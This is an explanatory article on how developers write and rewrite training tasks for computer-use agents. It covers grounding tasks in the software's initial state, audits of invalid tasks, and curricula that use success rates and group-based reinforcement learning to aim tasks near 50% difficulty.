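# Rewriting tasks for computer-use agents after earlier attempts

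## What does it mean to refine a task after an attempt?

Task refinement means changing a computer-use agent's task in response to what happened in one or more attempts at it. A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface, receiving pictures of the screen and responding with mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. Developers train and test these agents on tasks. Each task has a fixed starting point and some way of deciding whether the agent completed it. Good tasks are slow to write by hand, so many developers have a language model write them, and some also have the model rewrite a task after an agent has tried it. The model makes the task harder if the agent always completes it, simplifies it if the agent never does, and corrects it if it made no sense.

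For example, an agent might be asked to rename slide 5 to "Future Trends" in a slide deck open in LibreOffice Impress, a free presentation editor. When the agent stops, a short script reads the fifth slide's name from the saved file to check whether the agent succeeded. In *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026) generated a very similar training task, but they used language models instead of a script to judge success.

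### The agent, the task and the training

An attempt is a loop. The agent receives the instruction and a screenshot, and returns an action, such as a click at particular screen coordinates. The machine carries out the action, and the agent receives a new screenshot showing the result. For the slide deck, a competent agent might right-click the fifth thumbnail, pick the rename command, type the new name, confirm it and save. The loop stops when the agent declares itself finished or reaches a step limit. Papers often call one such run a rollout, and the ordered record of its screens and actions a trajectory.

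Agents tend to succeed much less often on longer tasks. The agent in *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which works from screenshots alone, scored 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of everyday desktop work. It fully completed only 18.5% of the long workflows in OSWorld 2.0, which took it 219 turns on average. Smaller models struggle even with slides. A seven-billion-parameter model that Xue and colleagues started from passed 31% of their slide-editing tests.

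A task has three parts, which *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) lists for the original OSWorld benchmark as an instruction in words, a snapshot of the machine, and a script that inspects the machine afterwards and returns a reward. The snapshot is a stored copy of a whole virtual computer, which the test software can restore at any time. In *OSWorld* (2024), a configuration file names the snapshot and adds whatever the task needs, for instance by downloading a file or opening a program. The result is the initial state. In *OS-Omni* (2026), the initial states include databases, application profiles, open windows and distractor items, to imitate a computer that somebody has already been using.

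The instruction, the starting state and the check together define the task. An agent can easily follow the instruction "Rename slide 5" if the deck has ten slides, but not if it has only four. If the agent renames the slide but doesn't save, the file still contains the old name. OSWorld's software can save the file before the checking script runs, so whether this agent passes may depend on a setting that the instruction doesn't mention.

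In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a judge (a script or another model) gives the attempt a reward, and the training software adjusts the model's internal weights so that the actions in well-rewarded attempts become more likely. Several of the systems described below use a group-based form. The model makes a number of attempts at the same task, often eight, and the software scores each against the rest:

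advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + a tiny constant)

Suppose two of eight attempts rename the slide and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The success rate, or share of attempts that succeed, is 0.25. This is also the mean reward, and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update makes the actions in the successes more likely and those in the failures less likely. The learning signal is the variation in reward among the attempts. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task.

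### Why a fixed set of tasks runs out

Tasks without a learning signal are common. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning, describes a bug-free training run whose reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the model could not do the chosen task at all. No group of attempts contained a success to learn from.

In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how common this defect is in a large task pool. Their agents write and run code rather than click through screens, but the training update is calculated the same way. In four attempts per task, the trial model never solved 72.7% of the pool and always solved 13.4%, so its results varied on only about one task in seven. Training on a random sample of the unscreened pool left the model's performance unchanged, while training on an equal-sized sample of tasks solved one to three times out of four improved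 it.

A screened task may not stay suitable, because its difficulty depends on the model and the model changes during training. Du and colleagues kept their screened pool fixed for three passes of training. Under one agent harness (the software that manages the model's prompts and tools), the share of groups with no variation rose from 44.7% to 51.4%, because the increase in tasks that succeeded every time was larger than the decrease in tasks that failed every time. Under another harness, the share stayed near 43%. A fixed pool can therefore become less useful as training continues, though how fast depends on the set-up.

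One response is to select again. Before a round of reinforcement learning, *Qwen-CUA* runs eight trial attempts at each candidate task and keeps the tasks with at least one success and at least one failure. Selection leaves the kept tasks unchanged and discards the rest, which would be six tasks in seven in a pool like Du and colleagues'. Rewriting is appealing largely because the discarded tasks already have working software and files, and a harder or easier version might be useful.

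Another problem with machine-written tasks is that some refer to things that do not exist. Jung, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report*, give the example of a request to open the Q3 report on a desktop that holds no such file. Such tasks waste attempts, and the researchers argue that a model trained on the resulting records also learns to invent what is missing. To catch these tasks before any attempt, they require the task generator, the model that writes the tasks, to supply yes-or-no preconditions with each goal, such as whether the file is on the desktop. The same model, under a different prompt, then checks each condition against the screenshot and the set-up file. If any condition fails, the generator is shown the failed answers and tries again.

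A validity check should reject a request to rename slide 5 of a four-slide deck. If it doesn't, the task's success rate will be zero, the same as that of a valid task that is too hard.

### Four occasions for a rewrite

Some rewriting happens between training rounds. In *SCALECUA*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) train an agent on a first pool of tasks and then collect its attempts. When the agent fails a task, a language model looks for the first step where the agent strayed from the goal and splits the task into smaller ones, each with its own starting state and check. For example, if the agent never manages to rename slide 5, it might next get the same deck with the rename box already open. When the agent succeeds, the model groups similar tasks and chains them into a single longer instruction. An agent that always manages the rename might next have to rename the slide, move it to the front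 and export the deck. Xue and colleagues also rewrite tasks between rounds, using each task's success rate to set the direction of the rewrite. Each new task is based on an earlier one, and after many rewrites the tasks can drift away from what anyone first wanted.

A task can also be rewritten during an attempt. If the instruction refers to slide 5 but the agent opens the deck and finds only four slides, a task generator following the run can change the instruction to slide 4 and let the agent continue. The check must change too, or it will fail an agent that followed the new instruction. Giving the agent missing information is different because the goal stays the same. Some training tasks in *Qwen-CUA* leave out a necessary detail, which a simulated user supplies if the agent asks. In the slide example, that detail could be the new name for slide 5. The check expects "Future Trends" from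 the start, so telling the agent the name doesn't change the task.

Relabelling means changing the instruction after an attempt to match what the agent did. For example, an agent that renames slide 4 by mistake has failed its original task. But if the instruction is changed to "rename slide 4", the same recorded clicks become a correct demonstration that another model can learn from by imitation. This needs no new attempt because the trajectory stays the same.

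The last case is refining a task while building or repairing a test, when an attempt is used to examine the task more than the agent. Lv and colleagues have one model propose a task and its check. A second model reviews both for ambiguity, and a third does a dry run on a live machine to test whether the goal is reachable and whether the check gives the right result. Faulty drafts go back for revision.

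Repairs continue after a benchmark is in use. Some tasks in ScienceBoard, a benchmark of scientific software, require an answer in a strict format, and Xue and colleagues saw many correct answers fail on the format alone. The benchmark's official fix adds formatting directions to the instruction. Xue and colleagues instead kept the instruction and changed the check, using a language model to compare the agent's answer with the correct one. Either repair can keep a correct answer from failing, but the first still requires the agent to follow formatting directions, while the second depends on another model's judgement. Similarly, if agents keep forgetting to save in the slide task, one could add "and save the file" to the instruction or have the test software save the file before it checks.

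### Advising the agent instead

Other methods keep the task the same and change the information the agent has when it tries again. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) is an early example for language-model agents. After a failed attempt, a language model writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The agent keeps up to three of these reflections in memory, the software resets the environment, and the agent tries the same task again. The model's weights do not change. On 134 household tasks in a text-only simulated world, the agent with reflections completed 130 within 12 successive trials, while the agent without them stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials.

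The same information can be advice or refinement, depending on whether it is placed before the instruction or written into it. Suppose an agent asked to rename slide 5 typed "Future Trends" into the title box, which changes the text on the slide but not the slide's name. Advice would be a note before the instruction explaining that the name is in the slide's properties. Refinement would put this in the instruction itself, and the version that Xue and colleagues published begins "Open Slide Properties for slide 5". A success after refinement is recorded for a new task, in which the user says where to look, while a success after advice is still recorded for the plain request to rename a slide.

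*DENSE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a recent advisory method, makes the separation explicit. It turns the trajectory of one attempt into a structured report for the next. A language model groups consecutive actions into subtasks, and those into larger ones. It condenses repeated tries at the same thing into a single entry that keeps the dead ends, the path that worked and the evidence for it. It marks a problem as solved only when a later observation confirms it. It summarizes finished parts briefly and gives more detail on unfinished ones. Unlike Reflexion, which needs some signal of failure, the method uses no score or hidden test result. The retry message consists of the report, a separator and the original instruction, in that order. The machine returns to its initial state, and the message warns the agent that files from the last attempt may be gone.

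Liu and colleagues tested this with four models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with three repetitions of each. The pass rate rose least for GPT-5.5, from 68.5% to 75.7%, and most for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 51.4% to 73.3% on the 81 tasks it could take. They retried every task, not just the failures, so a second try without help should on average have scored about the same as the first. The quality of the report also mattered. When another of the models, MiniMax-M2.7, received the raw record of its first attempt instead, its pass rate fell from 44.6% to 38.6%. None of the tasks involved a graphical interface, and gains of this size may not carry over to one.

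Advice can still make a task far easier without changing the task itself. In one case, the agent had to recover a password and write it to a file. On the first attempt, it found two fragments of the password but never wrote the file. The report on that attempt contained the complete password, assembled from the fragments, and a note that it still had to be written down. The retry passed after three tool calls. The instruction, initial state and check were unchanged, so this was not task refinement, but the retry's success rate is not comparable with that of an agent working without that advice. A developer who used that rate to set the next round of tasks would be making them harder based on the results of an agent that had been given the answer.

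## How is a goal derived from the initial state of the software?

A language model that writes tasks without seeing the software can only guess what is there, which leads to requests like the earlier one for a missing Q3 report. Xue and colleagues point out that training data rarely covers the particular states in which a program can start. *EnvScaler* (2026), a paper on agents that call software functions directly, gives the example of an agent that cannot cancel an order because the order is not in the database. *EnvScaler* generates the database first and then writes tasks from its contents.

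Researchers call this grounding. A grounded task refers to files, objects and functions that the agent will find when it starts. (In work on computer-use agents, the same word can also mean finding the right place on the screen to click.)

Ungrounded tasks also tend to resemble one another. *OS-Helix* (2026) reports that instructions are generic and repetitive when a generator relies mainly on the model's existing knowledge, so the OS-Helix generator explores each environment first. In *Adapting Web Agents with Synthetic Supervision*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained web agents on tasks that a model had generated from a few examples without visiting the websites, and the agents improved only slightly.

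Even a screenshot of the first screen may not be enough to write good tasks. *OS-Genesis* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of writing phone tasks. In one, the OpenAI model GPT-4o wrote them from an app's opening screens and some example tasks. In the other, a program first clicked through the app, and GPT-4o wrote tasks based on what the clicks did. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 trajectories from the first method completed 6.25% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, a benchmark of everyday phone use. The same model trained on 1,000 trajectories from the second method completed 17.41%. The gap was similar for two other models, but smaller on websites, at 7.05% against 10.79%. The tasks from exploration were also more varied, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from avoiding impossible tasks.

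### What the generator is given

Xue and colleagues use GPT-5 as the task generator in their system, ACuRL. The agent in training first operates the software, and GPT-5 generates tasks from the resulting screenshots and lists of actions, without ever operating the software itself.

First, the agent explores the program with no goal or restrictions. The record of this exploration is evidence of what the program can do. For example, if the agent opened the Slide Properties window, the generator can infer that slides have names and that a user can change them.

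An empty presentation would give the generator little to write about, so the researchers also collected real documents, emails and slides from the web. The agent opens each one and looks through it. Its prompt forbids it to modify, create, delete, send or save anything. If it renamed slide 5, for example, its screenshots would no longer match the file from which later attempts start. The prompt also tells it not to stop after a single section or view, since the generator would have no information about slides the agent hadn't viewed. The generator writes 32 tasks from each collected item and 256 for each round of training, so each round uses eight items. There were no such documents to collect for KAlgebra, a mathematics program, so the agent only explored it.

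In the published prompt, the generator receives the exploration record, screenshots of the initial state, and a summary of how the agent did on earlier tasks. The prompt has no separate place for the document review, so the review's screenshots are presumably included with those of the initial state. This would explain how a task can mention slide 5 of a deck that opens on slide 1.

Jung and colleagues also start from real documents, because empty spreadsheets and template slides don't support difficult tasks. They use 912 spreadsheets from online Excel forums, some with more than 100 columns and 20,000 rows, and presentations from a public research archive. The archive groups files that researchers published together. The pipeline copies a whole group to the desktop and opens one to three of the files, leaving the rest for the agent to find. A task can require the agent to compare two versions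 of a talk, or to move an appendix into the main deck.

The two teams disagree about how much the generator may mention. Xue and colleagues tell it not to invent elements that the initial state doesn't show. Jung and colleagues consider it too conservative to restrict tasks to the visible screen, because this excludes files that the set-up placed out of view, background browser tabs and programs that the user could start from a menu. They give the generator the set-up file as well as the screenshot. This allows more kinds of task, but it also lets the generator refer to things that the screenshot doesn't show, which makes the precondition checks described earlier more important. Training on their data raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score on OSWorld from 26.3% to 45.0%. However, they made part of the data without the checks and did not compare the two parts, so this gain provides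 little evidence of how well the checks work.

### What the generator may write

The ACuRL prompt describes the generator as a designer of software lessons and the agent as a learner. The generator must state each goal as a real user would, in one or two sentences, without describing a path through menus or using verbs such as "open", "select", "navigate to" and "choose". Every task starts from the state in the screenshots and uses only what they show. The generator uses the exploration record to judge what the program can do. The goal should be worth achieving for someone who uses the program, and the tasks in a batch should differ from one another. Each task needs a single explicit target and a single goal, precise enough for a system to decide without guessing whether the agent achieved it. The reply format describes the new task as a goal "derived from the initial state and refined through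 feedback".

Suppose the initial state is a presentation about a school trip. Slide 3 has the title "Costs" and a table with three rows: coach, £240; museum tickets, £180; lunch, £95. The exploration record includes a click that added a row to a table. An acceptable goal would be: "Add a row labelled 'Total' with the value £515 at the bottom of the cost table on slide 3." The table exists, the program can add rows, a teacher might well want a total, and the result is easy to check. Three other drafts break the rules:

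- "Change the hotel price on slide 3 to £300." The table has no hotel. A model that knows about school trips but hasn't seen this slide could easily write this.
- "Right-click the last row of the table on slide 3, choose Insert Row Below, and type 'Total'." This is a path of clicks. An agent could follow it without having to work out how to add a row.
- "Make some of the costs on slide 3 stand out." This leaves open which costs the user means and what the agent should do to them.

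A generator has to follow these rules reliably. According to Xue and colleagues, UI-TARS, one of the two agents they trained, follows instructions too poorly to write valid tasks. But the generator doesn't need to be as capable as GPT-5. After one round of training on tasks written by Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, the agent's pass rate on the slide-editing tests rose from 27.0% to 29.5%, compared with 30.8% after training on GPT-5's tasks. The difference between the two generators' results is smaller than the variation between repeated tests.

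### Natural requests and exact checks

The ACuRL prompt requires natural phrasing but bans "any", "some", "multiple", "a few", "such as" and choices of the form "A or B". Real users say "any" and "some". For example, a teacher might ask a colleague to make some of the costs stand out, and the colleague would probably put the largest one in bold.

The ban makes sense because Xue and colleagues use a language model to judge attempts against the instruction. The judge lists the instruction's requirements, looks for evidence of each one in the screenshots and actions, and fails the attempt if any requirement is unmet. For the total row, the requirements are clear: the right table, the bottom row, the label and the value. For "some of the costs", the judge would have to decide how many costs are enough and what counts as standing out, and it might decide differently for two identical attempts.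 The training software would then treat this difference as a learning signal.

Some tasks that contain a banned word are still easy to check. For "Put any one of the three costs in bold", a script could count the bold rows. The ban is broader than it needs to be, and it excludes useful tasks in which the agent has to make a reasonable choice.

The generated tasks don't always follow the rules, either. The slide-renaming task quoted earlier begins with the forbidden verb "Open" and includes directions for where to go. Another published task calls for a numbered list "with exactly these items", wording that is clear but sounds more like a test question than a request.

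Other pipelines have the same problem. *SoftwareGym* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes in each request whatever constraints the evaluation needs. Some requests sound natural, such as "Please turn on the favorites-only library filter." Another, to convert two images, specifies full file paths for the originals and the converted images, a width of 640 pixels, a quality setting of 72, the status that both rows of the queue must show, and which page must be open at the end, a detail few users would care about.

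Some of the detail can instead be kept in a separate check. In *OS-Helix*, the generator proposes an instruction together with observable conditions for success, and the check examines only the final state, so the agent can use any method. This can shorten the instruction, but if the check requires a quality setting of 72 and the instruction doesn't mention it, an agent that sensibly chooses 80 will fail. The pipeline therefore needs its separate review of whether each instruction is reachable, unambiguous and realistic. It also requires the check to give no reward to the initial state, which catches tasks that are already done, such as renaming a slide to the name it already has.

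It is hard to tell whether precise training tasks leave agents worse at handling vague requests. Xue and colleagues attributed only 7% of their best agent's failures to misunderstanding the instruction, compared with 37% to gaps in knowledge or planning. But those failures came from benchmark tasks with fixed success criteria, which are a poor test of how an agent handles a vague request. The Qwen-CUA tasks with a missing detail train this skill more directly.

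### How many tasks were still invalid

Xue and colleagues had people check 144 of ACuRL's tasks, sampled evenly across three rounds of training and six programs. The reviewers judged 136 (94%) meaningful and feasible. The other eight were invalid, mainly because of ambiguous wording, missing information, or functions the program lacked.

Invented objects are not among the main causes of invalid tasks, which suggests that the generator mostly based them on what the screenshots showed. But the researchers did not audit tasks written without the exploration or the documents, so we don't know how much either one helped. The sample is also small, and eight invalid tasks out of 144 is compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 11%. At the observed rate, a round of 256 tasks would contain about 14 invalid ones.

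The rules were supposed to prevent ambiguity and missing information, which are wording problems. Missing functions result from the limits of the exploration record. A few minutes of clicking reveals only some of what a program can do, so the generator has to guess the rest.

### Working backwards from actions

One way to avoid tasks that need functions the software lacks is to write a task only after an action has worked. In Sun and colleagues' pipeline, a program goes through the clickable elements of an app or website by fixed rules and calls GPT-4o only to fill in text fields. It saves each action with screenshots from before and after. GPT-4o then describes the single step, for example "click the dropdown to display options", and proposes a larger goal that could include it, such as configuring the application's settings. Finally, GPT-4o attempts the larger goal, which produces a trajectory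 for training.

The single step certainly works, since the program has already done it, but the larger goal is still a guess. Wang and colleagues object that such goals often refer to elements that don't exist, or assume an option or account state that the website doesn't have.

People can also write tasks that don't fit the actual state of the app. Sun and colleagues took 500 human-written tasks for the same apps, had GPT-4o attempt them and trained models on the results. These models did worse than models trained on an equal amount of data from the backwards method. The researchers suggest that some of the human tasks didn't match the app's state, and that GPT-4o may also have misread what the writers meant.

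Wang and colleagues also start from an action, but they choose actions more carefully because random clicking repeats itself and misses parts of a site. On each page, a language model groups the buttons, links and fields by function, such as account management or search and filters. A page has about six groups on average, and the pipeline tries up to two new elements from each. On a shop page with fifty product links and one link for returns, random clicking would mostly open products, while this method would probably reach the returns page early on. The model still proposes each goal from a single action, so some goals don't match the site, and the pipeline corrects those during the attempt.

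*MobileGUI-RL* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) derives goals from longer sequences of actions. An agent explores phone apps without a goal, preferring elements it hasn't tried and avoiding loops. GPT-4o then infers an instruction that would explain the whole sequence, such as "Set a recurring alarm for weekdays at 7 AM". Because the exploration had no purpose, many of the inferred instructions are ambiguous or too complex for the agent to carry out.

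Shi and colleagues filter these out by having a language model simulate the phone in text. The model describes the home screen as a list of elements, the agent picks an action, and the model describes the screen that would follow. A task enters the training set only if the agent reports success within a step limit. This saves time on real attempts, but the simulating model can make the same mistakes as an ungrounded generator. If the task is to delete a message from Anna, the model may describe an inbox that contains one even if the real inbox doesn't.

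### Building on what has already worked

Long tasks are harder to ground in the software's state, because their later steps depend on states that don't exist yet. *AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu et al., 2025) addresses this by building a long task from a series of short ones. A language model playing a randomly chosen person sees the desktop and proposes a task that takes at most five basic actions. An agent carries it out, and a second model checks the result. The first model then receives the history of earlier tasks and the latest screenshot, and proposes a follow-up task that depends on them. After up to six short tasks, another model merges them into one instruction. In one example, the person is a student at Kentucky Wesleyan College. The agent finds the college's academic calendar online, looks up the graduation date, opens the Calendar application, scrolls to an earlier month, creates an event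 called "Graduation Day" and adds a reminder.

Xie and colleagues compared this piece-by-piece method with asking a model to write a long instruction all at once. When the model wrote the instruction all at once, their agent produced a complete trajectory for 64% of instructions meant to take 5 to 10 actions, but only 11% of those meant to take 20 to 30. With the piece-by-piece method, the rate was 65% for tasks with one piece and still 52% for tasks with six. Some of the long instructions the agent failed on may have been possible but too difficult for it, so these rates don't directly measure how many tasks were invalid.

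Human reviewers judged 91% of 100 sampled AgentSynth tasks feasible and realistic. But a task can be possible without making much sense. In the graduation example, one version of the merged task asks the agent to scroll back from March 2025 to June 2024 in preparation for adding the graduation date. The graduation was on May 3, 2024, so the scrolling stops a month short. The agent had done this, so the task is possible, but it's hard to imagine a user asking for it.

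Jin and colleagues verify individual functions before writing any tasks. Their pipeline generates 182 desktop applications, and an agent tests each one with mouse and keyboard. The task generator may use only functions that have passed a test. It combines these functions into a single goal, and a program then rejects any task that needs an unsupported function or has an end state the agent can't reach.

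This is the most direct way to address the missing functions in ACuRL's audit, but it takes a lot of testing. In a sample of 20 applications, building and testing cost about $71 per application. The tasks are also limited to what the tests covered. For eight types of software, the verified functions included about 79% of the specific functions in comparable real programs.

Even when every function works, a particular combination of them might not. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) adds a test in which several different agents attempt the finished task. If one of them genuinely succeeds, the task is possible. If they all fail, it may be impossible or just too hard for them.

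## How does the success rate decide what the next task will be?

A feasible task can still be useless for training if the agent always completes it or always fails. The generator can't determine this from screenshots, so in ACuRL, Xue and colleagues have the agent attempt each task eight times. GPT-5 then writes a harder task if most attempts succeeded and a simpler one if most failed.

### One round of training

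For each program, the researchers run a round 0 followed by three rounds of training. In round 0 there are no earlier results, so GPT-5 writes small tasks that cover the program's basic and most common operations. The untrained agent attempts these tasks but doesn't learn from them. GPT-5 uses the results only to decide how difficult the round 1 tasks should be.

Each training round then has three stages:

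1. GPT-5 writes 256 new tasks, using the previous tasks and their success rates.
2. The agent trains for 75 steps. In each step it makes eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, a language model judges all 128 attempts, and the training software updates the agent's weights.
3. The updated agent makes eight more attempts at every task in the round, which give each task its success rate.

A task with a success rate above 70% counts as easy, one below 30% as hard, and anything between as medium. With eight attempts, the success rate is always a multiple of 12.5%, so zero to two successes mean hard, three to five mean medium, and six to eight mean easy. Setting the lower threshold at 26% or 37% instead of 30% would sort the tasks the same way.

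The evaluation adds 2,048 attempts to a round, the same number as 16 training steps. Judging them costs only about $8, based on Xue and colleagues' estimate of about $0.48 per training step. They put the cost of GPT-5's task writing at about $10 per round.

This loop evaluates the agent on tasks it has just practised. A round has 75 steps of 16 tasks each, or 1,200 groups of attempts, so the agent trains on each of the 256 tasks between four and five times on average. A success rate of 80% may therefore partly reflect familiarity with that particular document and instruction. Only the rates from round 0 describe tasks that the agent had never trained on.

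### Why aim for half?

Xue and colleagues chose their thresholds to keep tasks near a success rate of 50%. The reason lies in the group-based update, which learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that N attempts have mixed outcomes is

1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N

The two subtracted terms are the chance that every attempt succeeds and the chance that every attempt fails. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this formula for coding and mathematics, also with groups of eight.

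Mixed outcomes guarantee some learning signal, but not how much. To estimate its strength, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, calculated the average size of the advantage, ignoring its sign. With rewards of 0 and 1, the group mean in the advantage formula is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). A success therefore has an advantage of (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)), and a failure has one of −p/√(p(1 − p)). Successes make up a share p of the attempts and failures a share 1 − p, so the average size is

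p · (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) + (1 − p) · p/√(p(1 − p)) = 2√(p(1 − p))

This is largest at p = 0.5. The derivation treats the group's success rate as equal to the true rate, which is only roughly right for eight attempts.

| True success rate | Chance of mixed outcomes in eight attempts | Average size of the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 1.00 |
| 30% or 70% | 94% | 0.92 |
| 20% or 80% | 83% | 0.80 |
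| 10% or 90% | 57% | 0.60 |
| 5% or 95% | 34% | 0.44 |

Both measures change slowly in the middle and fall quickly towards the ends, so a task's success rate doesn't have to be very close to 50%. *DRIFT* (2026), a training method for reasoning problems, treats success rates from 20% to 80% as medium difficulty because at least 80% of groups should have mixed outcomes.

Xue and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues for the 30% and 70% thresholds, but the derivation shows only where the peak is. Chen and colleagues' own method doesn't need thresholds. It sorts existing problems into categories and draws more often from those where the average advantage has recently been large. The thresholds rest on a simpler argument, which Xue and colleagues also give, that with eight attempts, 3/8 and 5/8 are the nearest possible results on either side of one half.

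The curve is this flat partly because the formula divides by the standard deviation. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) points out that this division widens the range of useful difficulty. Without the division, the signal would be proportional to p(1 − p), and a task with a 10% success rate would provide 36% of the maximum signal rather than 60%.

That extra signal from hard tasks isn't always useful. When only one of eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is √7, or about 2.6, compared with 1 for each success when four of the eight succeed. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) warns that the update gives a lone success this large weight even if it happened by chance. For example, an agent that hits the right table cell by accident would become more likely to repeat whatever it did on the way there.

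Chen and colleagues compared their method, which aims for a 50% success rate, with drawing problems at random. On number puzzles harder than any in training, a three-billion-parameter model solved 54.2% with their method and 47.9% without it. A seven-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with the method, at 55.5% against 56.6%. Chen and colleagues suggest that stronger models can already handle hard problems and need a curriculum less. The experiments only involved selecting existing problems, so they support aiming for 50% but not any particular way of rewriting tasks to reach it.

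Zhu and colleagues also caution that 50% is a target for the signal, "not a global curriculum optimum". A task can have the ideal success rate for the update without teaching the agent anything. If a program crashes during half of all attempts, however skilful the agent is, the success rate will stay near 50% and the update will keep reinforcing whatever the agent happened to do when the program didn't crash. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, mentions this sensitivity to randomness as a weakness of the whole approach.

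The approach is older than language-model agents. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained simulated robots to move to given positions, including a four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze. Each robot earned a reward only on arrival, so it learned nothing from positions that it never reached. The researchers therefore trained the robots on "goals of intermediate difficulty", which they defined as positions that the robot reached in 10% to 90% of its attempts. A second network learned from these goals to propose more like them. Any lower limit under 25% and any upper limit above 75% gave practically the same result.

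Some assumptions in the maze research suit a maze better than an office program. One is that a robot trained on some positions will occasionally reach nearby ones. "Nearby" has an obvious meaning on a floor, but there is no comparable distance between renaming a slide and adding a row to a table, so ACuRL relies on GPT-5 to judge which tasks are slightly harder. The two methods also handle impossible goals differently. In the maze, a position inside a wall has a success rate of zero, so the robot stops practising it. In ACuRL, a task with no successes counts as hard, and GPT-5 writes a simpler task to prepare the agent for it, even if the original was invalid.

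### How much can eight attempts tell?

Suppose an agent's true success rate on a task is 50%. It then has a 71% chance of succeeding in three, four or five of eight attempts. In the remaining 29% of cases, the thresholds misclassify the task, as hard or easy equally often. In a round of 256 such tasks, about 37 would count as hard and 37 as easy. GPT-5 would write simpler tasks in response to the first group and harder tasks in response to the second, although the agent is equally good at both.

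Errors are more common near a threshold. A task with a true rate of 40% is misclassified 37% of the time, usually as hard. Hard and easy tasks are rarely confused with each other. A task with a true rate of 20% is classed as medium about one time in five, but as easy only about one time in 800.

Sixteen attempts per task would reduce the error at a true success rate of 50% from 29% to about 8%, but would require another 2,048 attempts per evaluation. That may not be worthwhile. If GPT-5 wrongly simplifies a medium task and the success rate rises to 80%, most groups will still have mixed outcomes. Wrongly making a task harder is more serious, because GPT-5 is prompted to increase the difficulty a lot, and the agent could go from succeeding half the time to never succeeding.

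GPT-5 has to guess how much harder or easier its new task will be, so even a perfect measurement of the success rate wouldn't put the next task at 50%. Zhu and colleagues adjust difficulty more controllably by changing the task's starting point while keeping the instruction the same. If only one or two of eight attempts succeed, the software replays the opening steps of a successful attempt, and the model continues from there. If six or seven succeed, the software replays the opening steps of a failed attempt, and the model has to recover from the mistakes in them. A controller adjusts the length of the replayed part based on the results.

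On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, this let a 14-billion-parameter model match the ordinary method's best score after 170 training steps instead of 300. In a run on mathematics problems, training converged fastest when the software adjusted difficulty in both directions. It took 211 steps without replay, 186 when the software only helped with hard problems, and 110 when it also made easy ones harder.

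Success rates on individual problems still varied widely. In the mathematics run, the average success rate after replay was between 48.5% and 51.5% for each class of problem, almost exactly on target, but mainly because problems that were too easy balanced problems that were too hard. Only 29% of the groups of eight attempts had three to five successes, compared with the 71% expected if every problem had a true success rate of 50%. Another 27% still had either no successes or eight.

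ACuRL controls difficulty less precisely. GPT-5 has no difficulty setting to adjust and is only asked for harder, simpler or similar tasks, and the agent trains on the new tasks without trying them first. It is unlikely that most of them have success rates between 30% and 70%.

### Two descriptions of the rewrite

In the body of their paper, Xue and colleagues describe how the generator rewrites a task based on the agent's success rate. After success, it writes a harder variant with additional skills or more steps. At a medium success rate, it keeps the core skills and changes the scenario. After failure, it breaks the task into subtasks that the agent can learn separately.

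The prompt in their appendix gives GPT-5 rather different instructions, except for medium tasks. After success, the new task must be much harder and must not resemble the old one in structure, meaning or phrasing. It also must not share the old task's type of goal, interface elements, verbs or area of the program, so a formatting task can't lead to another formatting task. After failure, GPT-5 must pick one skill that the old task requires and build an independent task around it, in a new scenario. The prompt explicitly rules out a simplified or partly completed version of the original.

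The school-trip presentation from the previous section illustrates the difference. The parent task is to add a row labelled "Total" with the value £515 to the cost table on slide 3. Suppose the presentation also has a timetable on slide 4 and a table of staff telephone numbers on slide 6.

| Successes in eight attempts | A new task that fits the body of the paper | A new task that fits the prompt |
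|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 | Add the "Total" row to the cost table, and a column headed "Per pupil" that divides every amount by 20. | Make the presentation advance by itself every ten seconds and start again after the last slide. |
| 3 to 5 | Add a row for the 16:30 departure at the bottom of the timetable on slide 4. | The same task. |
| 0 to 2 | Add an empty row at the bottom of the cost table. | Change the telephone number for Ms Shah on slide 6 to 555 0142. |

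The success rate on a mastered task means something different in each column. An agent that always adds the total row can already do the first part of the "Per pupil" task, so its success rate helps predict how hard that task will be, but it gives little evidence of whether the agent can make a presentation loop. When GPT-5 follows the prompt, the child task mainly inherits the request for more difficulty from its parent.

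This could still work reasonably well. If an agent succeeds at most of its tasks, harder tasks are probably a good idea whether or not they build on earlier ones, and unrelated tasks make it cover more of the program. *SEAgent* (2025), an earlier system that trains computer-use agents on generated tasks, instead uses close variants. It follows a success at "add a rectangle" with tasks such as adding a green rectangle or a red one with 50% transparency. The increase in difficulty is easy to follow, but an agent could spend a long time on rectangles before it practices other parts of the program.

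If GPT-5 follows the prompt's rules exactly, it moves the agent away from a failed task just after the agent has learned a prerequisite for it. Suppose the agent fails to add the total row, practises changing a telephone number instead, and masters that. The telephone task now counts as easy, so the next task must avoid tables altogether, even though returning to the total row would be more sensible. The agent gets back to the total row only if some unrelated task happens to lead there.

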